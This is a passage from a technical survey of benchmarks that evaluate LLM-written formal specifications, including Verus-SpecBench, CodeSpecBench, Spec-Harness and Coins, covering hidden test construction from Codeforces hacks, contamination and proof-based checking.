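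More generally, if R maps two different tests, t and t′, to the same value, P prints the same text for both, and this text cannot equal both t and t′. A parser that passes the check therefore keeps all the retained tests distinct. When the check fails, the pipeline returns the failure to the agent, which revises R and P until every retained test passes or the pipeline discards the attempt. Each bucket must have at least five converted cases at the end, and the pipeline takes a random sample of 200 from any bucket with more than 200.

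Requiring identical bytes is stricter than necessary. If a test has two spaces between numbers and the printer always writes one, the check fails even though the data are the same. This can exclude some usable tests from the benchmark, but it doesn't make any verdict wrong.

The check has a more serious gap, because a printer can undo a parser's mistake. Suppose the parser stores n in the field called `k` and k in the field called `n`, and the printer swaps them back. Every test comes back unchanged, but the input above now has `n: 20` and an array of five numbers, so a faithful precondition rejects it. Agarwal and colleagues list reordered fields among the errors they wanted to prevent, but the round trip misses them if the printer makes the matching mistake.

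Swaps of this kind are probably rare. For at least 86% of the problems, one of the tested models wrote a specification that passed every test case, which would be unlikely if the fields had the wrong names. An agent might notice a swap, because it sees a few sample tests both as text and as typed values. That leaves at most about 81 problems that no model solved, and some of those could have a faulty conversion rather than a difficult specification.

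The round trip also does not check whether the types are sensible. The input to problem 1051B is a single line with two integers, l and r, but the construction agent represented it as a list of intervals. All the tests convert back correctly, yet anyone writing a specification must take the first interval from the list and decide whether the precondition should require exactly one. The problem statement does not mention lists of intervals, and each test contains just one interval, so neither shows what the precondition should be.

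### The skeleton for problem 1197D

Agarwal and colleagues use problem 1197D to show what the agent receives. The input consists of an array a of n integers and two further integers, m and k. A subarray is a run of consecutive elements, and the subarray from position l to position r has the cost

cost(l, r) = a_l + … + a_r − k · ⌈(r − l + 1) / m⌉

where ⌈x⌉ means x rounded up. In other words, each started block of m elements costs k. The empty subarray has cost 0, and the task is to find the maximum cost. For the array [2, −4, 15, −3, 4, 8, 3] with m = 3 and k = 10, the best choice is the last five elements. They add up to 27 and take up two blocks, so the answer is 27 − 20 = 7.

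The agent edits a file called `solve.rs`. In simplified form, its main parts are:

```
// fixed types
struct In1 { n: i64, m: i64, k: i64, a: Seq<i64> }
struct Out { answer: i64 }

// the agent must write these two bodies
spec fn pre_spec(in1: In1) -> bool { }
spec fn post_spec(in1: In1, out: Out) -> bool { }

// optional, one of four proof helpers
proof fn post_spec_soundness_proof(in1: In1, out: Out) { }

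// fixed, one of four check functions
fn check_post_spec_soundness() {
    // marker: insert test input x
    // marker: insert test output y
    proof { post_spec_soundness_proof(x, y); }
    assert(!post_spec(x, y));
}
```

`i64` is a 64-bit integer and `Seq<i64>` is a sequence of them. Verus must also be able to translate the types into ordinary Rust, because the evaluator sometimes runs the specification as a program.

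Each bucket has a check function. The one shown is for incorrect outputs, so it asserts that `post_spec` rejects the pair. The function for correct outputs asserts the opposite, and two more check `pre_spec` in the same way. The file does not compile until the evaluator replaces the marker comments with a concrete test case.

The proof helpers are for facts about any input, not just one test, that help the solver confirm an assertion. An agent can leave them empty if Verus can verify the assertions without them. The agent may also add its own functions. If it changes a type, a check function or a marker, the evaluator rejects the file before running any proof.

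For 1197D, most of the precondition is a list of limits. n must be between 1 and 300,000, m between 1 and 10, k between 1 and 10⁹, and each element between −10⁹ and 10⁹. The postcondition takes more thought. A faithful version has to say that:

- the answer is at least 0,
- cost(l, r) ≤ answer for every l ≤ r,
- the answer is 0, or cost(l, r) = answer for some l ≤ r.

The first two conditions require that no subarray, including the empty one, has a cost greater than the answer. Without the third, the specification would accept 1,000,000 as the answer to the example. With only the third, it would accept 5, the cost of the element 15 on its own (15 − 10). None of the conditions describes an algorithm, so an agent can write a faithful postcondition for 1197D without knowing how to find the best subarray efficiently.

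### What the fixed types give away

The agent starts with a skeleton that names the inputs, three integers and a sequence, and specifies that the answer is one integer. The types also determine how to represent several test cases in one file or a rectangle's four sides. The agent still has to work out all the limits, any guarantees about the input, and the relation between input and output.

It must also connect data that the types store separately. `In1` contains the number n and the array, so a precondition for 1197D should state that the array has n elements. The hidden tests do not check this, because the pipeline discards hack inputs with the wrong number of values on a line as malformed text. An agent that omits the condition can therefore pass every test with an unsound precondition. That precondition would accept n = 7 with an array of three numbers, and a program that relied on n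 would try to read elements that do not exist.

Other benchmarks supply similar help. Xie and colleagues add starter code to each problem description, and Ye and colleagues provide a signature, which names the inputs and gives their types. VeriBench leaves more to the model, which receives a Python program and writes a whole Lean file. According to *veribench launch*, the evaluation checks whether the file compiles and has nontrivial formal content, and whether its theorems cover a reference specification. When exact comparison is too brittle, a human-audited LLM judge estimates coverage.

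Verus-SpecBench fixes the types because, if agents chose their own, the benchmark would need a separate parser for every submission before it could run the hidden tests. Agents could write the parsers themselves, but then a bug in a parser could be mistaken for a bug in the specification, and an agent could deliberately write a parser that hides a specification's bugs. The other option is to have a judge compare specifications, which brings back the errors that tests were supposed to avoid.

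Because the benchmark fixes the data types, it does not test whether an agent can choose a good data model, which is an important part of writing a specification. A good data model can make some mistakes impossible. In problem 1051B, the program must pair up all the integers from l to r so that the two numbers in each pair have no common factor above 1, or print "NO" if this cannot be done. The fixed output type has a yes-or-no field and a separate list of pairs, so it can represent "NO" together with a list of pairs. A person free to choose the type might use an optional list, which is either absent or present, so this contradiction could not arise. Fixed types can therefore make a task harder as well as easier. All the agents in the experiments worked with fixed types, so their scores do not show which effect is larger.

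### Public problems and training data

Codeforces problems, solutions, official tests and hacks are all public, so a model may have seen them in training, including test cases that the benchmark hides from the agent. The evaluation set contains no problems from after December 2025, and the models tested came out only a few months later.

Training data can contain material closely related to a test problem even after a developer has removed exact copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for "semantic duplicates", which are training examples that reword a test problem, generalize it or supply the idea needed to solve it. They used the language model Olmo 3 because its training data are open. They searched 1% of the pretraining text and all the data from later training stages automatically for the closest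 matches to each benchmark problem, then asked an LLM to judge the matches.

At least one semantic duplicate turned up in the pretraining text for 75.9% of a test set of Codeforces problems. This is a lower bound, since the search covered only a small part of that text and the 100 closest matches per problem. Easier problems were more likely to have duplicates, which is a concern for a benchmark with a median rating of 1200. The best standard method for removing test problems from training data removed only 6.5% of these duplicates, and all the methods together removed about 11%.

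These duplicates were programming problems, not Verus specifications, so a model that remembers a solution to 1197D still has to write the three conditions above. Xie and colleagues similarly argue that remembered solutions cannot explain the main results on VeriContest, because GPT-5.5 solved 97.51% of the problems in code but did far worse at specifications and proofs.

They also compared their reference material with 2.66 million public Rust files. On average, 28.1% of the ten-token sequences in the reference programs appeared in those files, compared with 6.1% for specifications and 0.7% for proofs. This is weak evidence, because the specifications and proofs were new when the benchmark appeared and exact matching misses anything reworded.

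The argument from low scores also holds only while scores stay low. Claude Opus 5.5 has proved all of VeriContest's theorems in Lean, so the low proof scores of earlier models don't show what newer models have memorized. Its success doesn't show memorization either, because the benchmark publishes proofs in Verus, not Lean.

Agarwal and colleagues published links to the Verus-SpecBench tasks and a dashboard with logs of the agents' work. This creates a new risk that future training data will contain specifications for the 581 problems, including specifications that passed every test.

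The usual remedy is to add problems newer than the model's training data. Agarwal and colleagues designed the pipeline for this, and Codeforces contests keep supplying new problems. Testing a model on the current benchmark costs at most about $1,450 at the limit of $2.50 per problem, so retesting older models whenever the set changes would be affordable. However, new problems need time to collect enough hacks, and many will never collect enough.

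A model can't recall the answers to new problems, but it can still benefit from having trained on many similar ones. Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on rewritten versions of half the items in a benchmark. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the unseen half. Accuracy on unseen items still rose by 10 to 11 points when duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, which they estimate is the natural rate.

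The gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks, although the comparison benchmarks were imperfect. Spiesberger and colleagues did not run the training experiment on Codeforces problems, and the size of the effect varied between the benchmarks they used. But if the same holds for contest specifications, a model could do well on new Codeforces problems largely because it was trained on similar ones, and do worse on specifications for other software.

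A small set of new problems also gives an imprecise score. With 50 problems, a model that scores 78% could have a true success rate anywhere from about 67% to 89% because of sampling error alone. Agarwal and colleagues do not report results by contest date, so their figures cannot show whether models did better on older problems.

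## Building the hidden test set

A test set for specifications needs cases to accept and cases to reject. Anyone with a trusted program can get cases to accept by running it on valid inputs and recording the outputs. Cases to reject are harder to get because, although every input has endless wrong outputs, most are so obviously wrong that even a carelessly written specification rejects them. The useful ones look plausible, like position 3 in the array with three 20s. Researchers have obtained them from faulty programs, by making small changes to correct outputs, and from contestants' failed submissions. Verus-SpecBench takes them from Codeforces hacks.

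### Wrong programs and altered outputs

In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) asked LLMs to turn descriptions of functions into postconditions written as ordinary Python or Java assertions. Each Python problem had a hidden reference program r and a set T of test inputs. A postcondition passed the first check if it was true of the pair (i, r(i)) for every i in T. The researchers called this property correctness.

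A postcondition that is always true also passes this check, so the second check used wrong programs. Software testers traditionally make these by changing one or two operators in a correct program, for example `<` to `<=`. Endres and colleagues considered such edits a poor match for real bugs, which can involve a different loop or library function. They had an LLM write many solutions to each problem, then kept those that gave a wrong output on at least one test input and also differed from one another. If CM is this set of wrong programs, the score for a postcondition is

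|{c ∈ CM : post(i, c(i)) is false for some i ∈ T}| / |CM|

In words, it is the share of wrong programs that the postcondition catches on at least one input.

GPT-4 produced postconditions that passed the first check for up to 96% of the problems, and these caught up to 81% of the wrong programs on average. The generated postconditions also caught 64 bugs in Defects4J, a collection of historical bugs in Java projects. One was in a function that reversed the direction of a line but kept only about ten digits of precision. A postcondition requiring the new direction to be the exact negative of the old one caught it.

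This score is lenient, because a postcondition gets full credit for a wrong program if it rejects even one of the program's wrong outputs. The method also assumes that each input has one correct output. If a problem allows several, a program that prints a different correct answer counts as wrong, and a faithful postcondition loses points for accepting it.

*Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) adapted the idea to Dafny. Dafny specifications can contain quantifiers that ordinary code cannot evaluate, so a verifier checked the specification against each fixed input and output. The paper also replaced the wrong programs with altered outputs. A script produced these by flipping true and false, adding or subtracting a number up to 10, changing or appending a character, or dropping or inserting an array element. Each problem had three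 tests, with up to five altered outputs per test.

In one problem, the task is to find the elements that two arrays share. For [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], these are 4 and 5. GPT-4's postcondition required every element of the result to be in both arrays and no element to appear twice. Reviewers in an earlier project had given this specification their highest rating, "strong". But it accepts [4] alone, because it doesn't require the result to contain all the shared elements. The specification rejected only 60% of the altered outputs.

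Lahiri found at least two more "strong" specifications with gaps. One, for the largest difference between any two elements of a list, required only that the result be no smaller than any difference, so any sufficiently large number would satisfy it. The scores otherwise mostly agreed with the human ratings, though the script could handle only 64 of the 153 specifications.

### Invalid inputs

Neither of these projects tested preconditions. Chen and colleagues tested them in the function-level half of CodeSpecBench, which has 2,494 problems from LeetCode. Three LLMs wrote valid and deliberately invalid inputs, and the team submitted them to LeetCode's online judge. They labeled the inputs it rejected as invalid and recorded its output for each of the others as the correct output. They aimed for 50 of each per problem. To get incorrect outputs, they had three other models solve the problems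 and kept every output that differed from the judge's, an average of 67.8 per problem.

GPT-5-mini scored highest, at 47.0%. Its specifications accepted everything they should on 82.0% of the problems but rejected everything they should on only 59.7%. Most of the other models, all from 2025 or earlier, also wrote specifications that were too loose more often than too strict.

Some of these invalid inputs test very little about the problem. If a function takes two numbers, the input ("a", "b") tests only whether the precondition checks types. That is a fair test in Python, where a caller can pass anything. Type errors made up 24.9% of GPT-5-mini's failed test cases. In Verus, the types already exclude such inputs, so a model could do worse on CodeSpecBench than on Verus-SpecBench partly because it forgets to check types.

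*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) evaluates specifications for Java methods written in the Java Modeling Language (JML). It gives each specification four scores, one for each possible error, so that its author can see which part to change and in which direction. An input counts as valid if a reference version of the method returns normally, and as invalid if the method throws an exception or takes too long. The team made incorrect outputs by altering correct ones, as in Lahiri's work. For each method, they selected five input-output pairs that together run as much of the code and expose as many small edits to it as possible.

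Misu and colleagues scored 14,934 specifications that a verifier had already accepted. Only 35.6% reached 0.75 on both postcondition scores. About a quarter scored zero on every measure, because they had no postcondition or because the model had changed the code it was supposed to specify.

Houdini, an older tool that fills in templates and deletes every condition the verifier can refute, produced the most extreme results. Its specifications verified for 94% of the methods in one collection, but only 2% of the methods got a specification that reached the threshold. A verifier assumes preconditions are true and never refutes them, so Houdini keeps them all, even when they contradict each other. In 90.7% of its verified specifications with a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input, so there was nothing left to prove. Testing the precondition on a single valid input is enough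 to detect this.

Counting inputs as invalid only when the program fails on them works for only some promises. The leftmost binary search from the first section returns -1 without an error on the unsorted array [3, 2, 3] with k = 2. Under this rule, that input would be valid with -1 as its correct output, and a faithful precondition would lose points for rejecting it. The rule makes sense if the aim is to describe what existing code does, as it is for Misu and colleagues, but it would be wrong for a contest problem, whose text defines which inputs are valid.

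The threshold of 0.75 also lets some errors through, such as the postcondition that accepts any position holding k. The tool alters an integer output by adding or subtracting 1 or 2, and also tries 0. On [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] with k = 20, the correct output is 1, so the altered outputs are -1, 0, 2 and 3. The postcondition wrongly accepts 2 and 3. On an array where k occurs only once, it rejects all the altered outputs. If one of the five test pairs has repeats of k, the specification therefore scores about 0.9, well above the threshold. Two human raters checked 100 specifications, and the threshold agreed with their overall judgment on 67. Most of the disagreements involved preconditions that were too strong, which the two postcondition scores don't measure directly.

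Misu and colleagues also tested whether the scores help agents write better specifications. They divided the tests for each method into two lists with no tests in common. Agents could ask for their scores on the first list, but the final evaluation used the second, so an agent could not improve its result merely by fitting its specification to the first. On 120 methods, the share of specifications reaching the threshold rose from 60% to 75% for the coding agent Codex.

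### Contestants' failed submissions

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses mistakes made by people. Its benchmark has 1,403 C programs for 500 contest problems, and 903 of the programs are submissions that gave wrong answers. The model receives a problem and one program, without being told whether the program is correct. It writes a specification in ACSL, a specification language for C, and a verifier checks the program against it.

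A faithful specification should make verification fail if the program is wrong. But verification can fail for many other reasons, so the team also ran each specification on up to 40 tests, prioritising those where the program's output was wrong. They used the results to identify specifications that were faithful, too weak to exclude the bug, or "misled", meaning that they described the program's faulty behaviour instead of the problem.

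Each of the three models wrote a faithful specification for about a quarter of the faulty programs. When a faulty program did pass verification, the specification was more often misled than weak. The difference was largest for GPT-5.5, with 27 misled specifications and 6 weak ones. This fits the study's result for correct programs, where models produced verifiable specifications more often from the code alone (22.7%) than from the code and the problem text together (18.5%). Restating what the code does seems to be easiest for models, which is harmless only when the code is right. Verus-SpecBench gives the agent no program to copy, although an agent could still write a faulty one itself.

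The estimate of one quarter is rough. A specification counts as faithful if the program fails verification and the specification accepts fewer than 60% of the wrong outputs. The rule doesn't check whether the specification rejects correct outputs, so a postcondition that is always false could count as faithful. In practice, the rule was stricter than human reviewers, who judged 41 of 150 sampled specifications faithful, while only 29 met the rule. Agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.51 and 0.57, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The rule also could not classify 42% of GPT-5.5's well-formed specifications, which tended to be complicated.

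| Work | Source of invalid inputs | Source of incorrect outputs | Standard for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endres and colleagues | None | Wrong programs written by an LLM | Share of wrong programs caught |
| Lahiri | None | Altered correct outputs | Share of altered outputs rejected |
| Chen and colleagues | LLM-written inputs that LeetCode refuses | Wrong programs written by LLMs | Every test passes |
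| Misu and colleagues | Inputs on which the method fails | Altered correct outputs | Four scores, usually with a threshold of 0.75 |
| Wang and colleagues | None | Contestants' wrong submissions | Faulty program fails verification, under 60% of wrong outputs accepted |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Hacks that Codeforces refuses | Contestants' programs, run on hacks | Every test passes |

### From a hack to a test case

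Verus-SpecBench uses Codeforces hacks to add to all four buckets, including the valid inputs and correct outputs that the official tests already supply. In a hack, a participant proposes an input i against a program p that has passed the official tests. A program called a validator first checks whether i follows the rules in the problem statement. If it does, Codeforces runs p on i, and a second program, the checker, judges the output.

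| Verdict | Added to the tests of `pre_spec` | Added to the tests of `post_spec` |
|---|---|---|
| The validator refuses i | i as an invalid input, if it is well-formed | Nothing |
| The validator accepts i, and the checker refuses p's output | i as a valid input | i with p's output, as an incorrect output |
| The validator accepts i, and the checker accepts p's output | i as a valid input | i with p's output, as a correct output |

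A successful hack therefore usually produces an incorrect output. If p crashes or runs out of time, there may be no output to judge, in which case the hack can contribute only its input.

Failed hacks are useful too, especially for problems with several correct answers. The official tests give one accepted output for each input, but other people's programs may print other correct outputs, which can expose a postcondition that accepts only the official answer.

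Participants often propose the same hack against several programs, so the pipeline removes duplicates. It keeps nearly all the tests hidden: the agent sees only three samples, all cases to accept, and must work out from the problem text what to reject. The scores of all three leading models fall when this part of the test set is included.

Agarwal and colleagues prefer hacks to generated tests because people wrote the hacks to break real programs that were almost correct. They cite research from 2025 that found LLMs bad at constructing such inputs. Newer models may well be better at this, which would help anyone building a similar benchmark for software that has no archive of hacks.

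### Choosing four sticks

Problem 1027C shows what the different kinds of test case can catch. Its input contains one or more lists of stick lengths. From each list, the program must choose four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible P²/S, where P is the perimeter and S is the area.

Suppose a hack has "hello" where the number of lists should be. Codeforces rejects it, but it is useless as a test because the parser cannot turn the text into a value of type `In1`, so `pre_spec` never runs on it.

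An input with a stick of length -1 is well-formed, so the parser converts it. But the problem allows only lengths from 1 to 10,000, so the precondition has to reject it.

Another hack is a single list of 100 sticks with lengths 1000, 1001 and so on up to 1099. Every number is within its limits, but no two sticks have the same length, so they cannot form a rectangle. The problem statement guarantees that a rectangle is always possible. A faithful precondition must therefore require that some length occur at least four times, or that two different lengths each occur at least twice. The model Kimi K2.6 wrote a precondition that left out this requirement and accepted the 100 sticks.

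Like the length-only precondition in the first section, this one would make correct programs fail verification, because no output for the 100 sticks can satisfy a faithful postcondition.

The pipeline searches the validator's error message for certain patterns to separate malformed inputs from those that break a promise. Mistakes here are fairly harmless. If a malformed input gets through, the parser should fail on it later, and if the pipeline discards a well-formed input, the benchmark only loses a test.

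The most instructive incorrect output comes from a hack with ten lists. The eighth has 17 sticks: eleven of length 1 and two each of lengths 3, 9 and 15. The hacked program chose 9, 9, 15 and 15. These sticks are all in the list and they form a rectangle, with a perimeter of 48 and an area of 135, so

P²/S = 48²/135 ≈ 17.07

Four sticks of length 1 form a square with P²/S = 4²/1 = 16, which is smaller than the value for the program's rectangle. The rectangle is feasible but not optimal, and the postcondition must reject the whole output because of this one list.

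GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a postcondition that accepted it. The model had written a helper function to compare the ratios of two rectangles, but the postcondition never used it. Kimi K2.6's postcondition was weaker still, requiring only that the four numbers form two equal pairs.

| Sticks in the list | Incorrect output | Condition that excludes it | GPT-5.3-Codex | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 10000, 10000 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Lengths are between 1 and 10,000 | rejects | accepts |
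| 1, 1, 10000, 10000 | 12, 12, 1, 1 | The sticks come from the list | rejects | accepts |
| The 17 sticks above | 9, 9, 15, 15 | No other choice has a smaller ratio | accepts | accepts |

Altering correct outputs would probably not have exposed GPT-5.3-Codex's error. The correct answer for the 17 sticks is 1, 1, 1, 1, and changing one number gives something like 1, 1, 1, 3, which isn't a rectangle, so even Kimi K2.6's postcondition rejects it. An output can expose a missing optimality condition only if it satisfies all the other conditions. Programs that search for the best answer in the wrong way naturally produce such outputs.

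### How many tests are enough

Within the limits of 5 and 200 test cases per bucket, the numbers vary widely.

| Bucket | Median per problem | Mean per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid inputs | 12 | 21 |
| Valid inputs | 97 | 80 |
| Incorrect outputs | 29 | 55 |
| Correct outputs | 93 | 78 |

The means add up to 234 test cases per problem, or about 136,000 in the whole benchmark. The two categories of cases to reject are smaller because they depend on hacks, and they are spread unevenly across problems. For incorrect outputs, the mean is almost twice the median of 29, so some problems have far more cases than that.

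To find out whether this is enough, Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would have happened with fewer tests. Suppose a bucket has T tests and a specification passes P of them. If someone keeps only k tests, chosen at random, there are C(T, k) possible selections, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The error goes unnoticed if all k tests are among the P that the specification passes, which happens in C(P, k) of the selections. The chance of catching the error is therefore

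1 − C(P, k)/C(T, k)

If k is larger than P, then C(P, k) is zero and at least one failing test is certain to be included.

Take the median bucket of incorrect outputs, with T = 29, and keep k = 10. If the specification fails only one test, P is 28 and most of the factors cancel:

1 − C(28, 10)/C(29, 10) = 1 − 19/29 ≈ 0.34

If it fails three tests, P is 26:

1 − C(26, 10)/C(29, 10) = 1 − (19 × 18 × 17)/(29 × 28 × 27) ≈ 0.73

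So ten tests will probably catch an error that shows up in three of the 29 cases, but will usually miss one that shows up in only one. To calculate the chance of catching an error across a whole problem, Agarwal and colleagues multiply the chances of missing it in each of the four buckets and subtract the product from 1. This treats the four random selections as independent.

Agarwal and colleagues applied this to all the specifications that fail the full test set. In most buckets, the chance of detection was close to its maximum after a few dozen tests. The correct-output bucket needed the most tests, and for some models the chance of detection was still rising at 50 to 75. The models' overall scores dropped steeply with the first few tests and changed little after 25 to 50 per bucket. They conclude that the benchmark has enough tests to catch most of the failures these buckets can expose.

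Part of this flattening occurs simply because half of the problems have 12 or fewer invalid inputs, so raising the limit from 12 to 50 adds none for them. The curve for invalid inputs would level off even if new ones kept exposing new errors. The same is true to a lesser extent of incorrect outputs, since half of the problems have 29 or fewer.

The calculation also leaves out errors that no test in the pool exposes. A specification whose only errors are of this kind passes every test, so P = T and the formula gives zero for every k. It counts as a success and is not among the failures that the curves describe. The curves would therefore still flatten if the pool had no test for some type of mistake.

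A small bucket of tests can easily miss an error. Suppose a precondition wrongly accepts one in ten of the invalid inputs that people typically submit. It would correctly reject all 12 such inputs drawn at random with probability 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28, and all 29 with probability about 0.05. Counting the specifications that fail exactly one test would give a better idea of how many errors the tests miss. Each of these specifications would have passed without that one test, so if there are many, a larger pool would probably catch more errors.

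### Gaps in the pool

Losing the shortened tests makes some conditions almost impossible to check. Problem 1027C limits the total number of sticks across all lists to one million, and a well-formed input that breaks only this limit is at least two megabytes of text. A precondition that omits the limit can therefore probably pass every test.

Another gap arises because hackers want to break programs. Many hacks are meant to make a slow program exceed its time limit. These may contribute a valid input, but they do little to test a specification, which doesn't restrict running time. Invalid inputs get into the archive mostly because a hacker has made a mistake, so they cover the rules that hackers tend to overlook. If nobody has ever proposed an input that breaks a particular rule, a precondition can omit that rule without penalty.

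People who write specifications also make mistakes that programmers don't. A programmer never has to state that the array is sorted in the search problem, or that the rectangle is the best one in 1027C. Hacks therefore expose the omission of such conditions only when a program happens to produce an output that reveals it or a hacker submits an input that violates the problem's guarantees. A benchmark could find more of these errors by taking two specifications that pass all the tests, searching for a case on which they give different results, and using the Codeforces validator or checker to determine which result is correct.

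Labelling errors have the opposite effect, because they make faithful specifications fail. Lahiri found some in the Dafny dataset, where people had copied tests from Python by hand. One test gave the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125, and another had 31 instead of 32. Three specifications that reviewers had rated "strong" failed the correctness check because of such errors.

In Verus-SpecBench, a specification must pass every test, so a single wrong label is enough to fail a task. Each problem has 234 tests. If one label in 10,000 were wrong and the errors were spread evenly, about 2% of the tasks would contain at least one wrong label. If one in 1,000 were wrong, about 21% would.

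The true rate of wrong labels is probably low. The labels come from the validators and checkers that Codeforces uses in real contests, where participants have good reason to complain about mistakes. At least one model solved 86% or more of the problems, which also suggests that few labels are wrong. A benchmark that gave partial credit, as those by Lahiri and by Misu and colleagues do, would be less sensitive to a wrong label, but it would also give a high score to a specification that fails on a single rare case.

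## Deciding whether a specification accepts a test case

A labelled test case is useful only if the benchmark can determine whether the agent's specification accepts it. The specification is a logical formula, and it can't be run directly like a program if it contains a condition such as "for every integer". A benchmark can either use a prover to show that the formula holds for the test case, or translate the formula into a program and run that. Both methods can fail on a faithful specification, because a prover may miss a proof that exists and a translated program may crash or take too long.

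### Asking for a proof

A person can check in seconds whether the faithful postcondition for the search problem accepts the output 1 for the array [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] with k = 20. The solver has to treat this as a problem in logic, choosing instances for each "for all" and finding an example for each "there exists". Recursive definitions make this harder because Verus unfolds them only one level by default. If the solver stops without an answer, the proof fails just as it would if the specification rejected the output.

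Misu and colleagues rely on proof alone for their Java specifications. For each test pair, their tool replaces the method's body with statements that fix the parameters to the test input and return the test output. The verifier then checks this stub against the formula

ψ(x) ⇒ φ(x, y)

where ψ is the precondition and φ the postcondition. The original method never runs.

This formula treats a specification as a contract that covers only valid inputs. But a mistake in the precondition can then hide one in the postcondition. If the precondition ψ is wrongly false for a valid input, the implication is true for every output, correct or not. Verus-SpecBench avoids this by testing `post_spec` on its own. Agents can still make the postcondition depend on the precondition by calling `pre_spec` inside `post_spec`, as GPT-5.3-Codex did for problem 1051B. A precondition that is too strong then makes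 the postcondition reject correct outputs as well.

### Coins

In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the limits of proving single test cases. Their framework, Coins, uses the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq). An SMT solver searches for proofs by itself, but Rocq needs to be given a proof to check, which in Coins an LLM writes.

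Coins covers all 164 HumanEval problems. The model receives the English description and a correct Python program, and writes a specification in Rocq. One problem asks for a list in which the elements at positions divisible by three are sorted and the others stay where they are. The specification has three conditions: the output is a rearrangement of the input, the other positions are unchanged, and the positions divisible by three are in order. To test the specification on the list [2, 1, 3, 7, 8, 9, 10], which should be returned unchanged, an LLM has to prove that all three conditions hold.

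The framework has an average of 756 correct input-output pairs per problem, from an extended version of HumanEval, and 10 incorrect pairs, from deliberately broken versions of the Python program. A specification goes through four stages:

1. Rocq compiles it.
2. The LLM proves that it accepts the first correct pair.
3. The LLM proves that it accepts all the other correct pairs, using the first proof as a template.
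4. For each incorrect pair, the LLM judges whether the specification accepts it. If the LLM thinks so, it tries to prove this, and a successful proof eliminates the specification.

The LLM has up to three attempts at each proof and sees Rocq's error message after each failure.

Yang and colleagues justify this design with a probability model. If a specification accepts a pair, the LLM finds a proof with some probability p, which depends on the specification, the pair and the LLM. If the specification rejects the pair, the probability is zero, because Rocq never accepts a proof of a false statement. A proof is therefore conclusive, but a failure could mean either that the specification is wrong or that p is low.

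Coins therefore treats a failed proof as inconclusive but still eliminates the specification. It never requires a proof that the specification rejects the test case, which can be harder to find. So a weak prover lowers scores in the third stage and raises them in the fourth, where a specification that is too weak survives unless the LLM notices the weakness and proves it.

The third stage requires a very reliable prover. If the probability p of proving each of 756 pairs were 0.99 and the attempts were independent, the chance of proving them all would be 0.99⁷⁵⁶, or about 1 in 2,000. At p = 0.999, it would be 47%. In practice, the proofs for one specification resemble each other, so successes and failures cluster and the chance of proving them all is higher.

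To choose a prover, Yang and colleagues had experts write and cross-review a specification for every problem, which took several person-weeks. They then tested six LLMs on these specifications. The best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, proved the first correct pair for 75.61% of the specifications but all the correct pairs for only 30.49%. A model that wrote exactly the same specifications as the experts would therefore score about 30%.

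With Gemini as the prover, the specifications that the six models wrote scored between 1.22% and 28.05%.

| Source of the specifications | Compiled | First pair proved | Passed all stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7.93% | 4.27% | 1.22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.51% | 15.24% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4o | 14.63% | 12.20% | 4.27% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 59.76% | 45.12% | 14.63% |
| GPT-5 | 67.07% | 46.34% | 15.24% |
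| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 78.05% | 60.98% | 28.05% |
| Experts | – | 75.61% | 30.49% |

Gemini came close to the experts, but this doesn't show that its specifications were nearly as good. Yang and colleagues took the best model's successful specification for each problem, which gave them 59 from LLMs and 50 from experts. Only 29 problems were in both groups, so on 30 problems an LLM's specification succeeded and the experts' did not. This is most likely because the LLM's version was easier to prove things about.

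Proofs failed for reasons unrelated to whether the specification was right. The LLM sometimes wrote steps for goals that Rocq had already solved automatically, and it struggled with standard library concepts such as "is a rearrangement of". Large numbers also caused crashes, because Rocq's simplest natural number type represents n as n nested applications of "add one".

Yang and colleagues also estimated how much the prover matters. When each model had to prove its own specifications, an average of 7.8% passed the third stage. That rose to 10.9% when Gemini did all the proving, and to 12.9% when the models instead worked on the experts' specifications. So both the prover and the specifications noticeably affected the score.

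The fourth stage eliminated nothing. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that, for simple problems, a specification that accepts all the correct pairs is usually precise enough. This is plausible for HumanEval, but it does not follow from the third stage, since a postcondition that is always true would also accept every correct pair, with trivial proofs. Some weak specifications may instead have survived because the LLM misjudged them. On Verus-SpecBench, whose problems are harder, the test cases that a specification should reject do lower the scores.

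All six models date from 2025 or earlier. Since Claude Opus 5.5 has proved all of VeriContest's theorems about programs, a current prover would probably succeed on far more than 30.49% of the experts' specifications. Failed proofs would then be rarer but no easier to interpret. Proving would also still take a lot of compute. The Coins experiments took more than 100,000 proof attempts, whereas running a compiled specification on a small test takes almost no compute.

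### Definitions that compute and definitions that relate

Rocq offers two main ways to define something by recursion. A `Fixpoint` is a function that Rocq can evaluate. For example, a `Fixpoint` that sums a list returns 0 for the empty list, and for any other list it adds the first element to the sum of the rest. An `Inductive` definition gives rules for when a relation holds. In the same example, the rules are that the empty list has the sum 0, and that if a list has the sum s, the same list with x in front has the sum x + s. Rocq can show that [2, 3] has the sum 5 by evaluating the `Fixpoint`, but with the `Inductive` definition a proof has to apply the rules one by one.

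The experts used `Fixpoint` in about 40% of their specifications. The three strongest models used it about as often (33.6% to 43.9%), while the weaker models rarely did. Yang and colleagues rewrote the experts' specifications without it. The rewritten versions were longer and harder to read, and Gemini completed far fewer proofs about them.

Thakur and colleagues ruled out executable definitions in CLEVER's reference specifications so that models could not copy them into their programs. Coins doesn't require a program, so this rule is unnecessary there. Yang and colleagues point out that a specification usually combines executable and non-executable definitions.

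### One test through the decision tree

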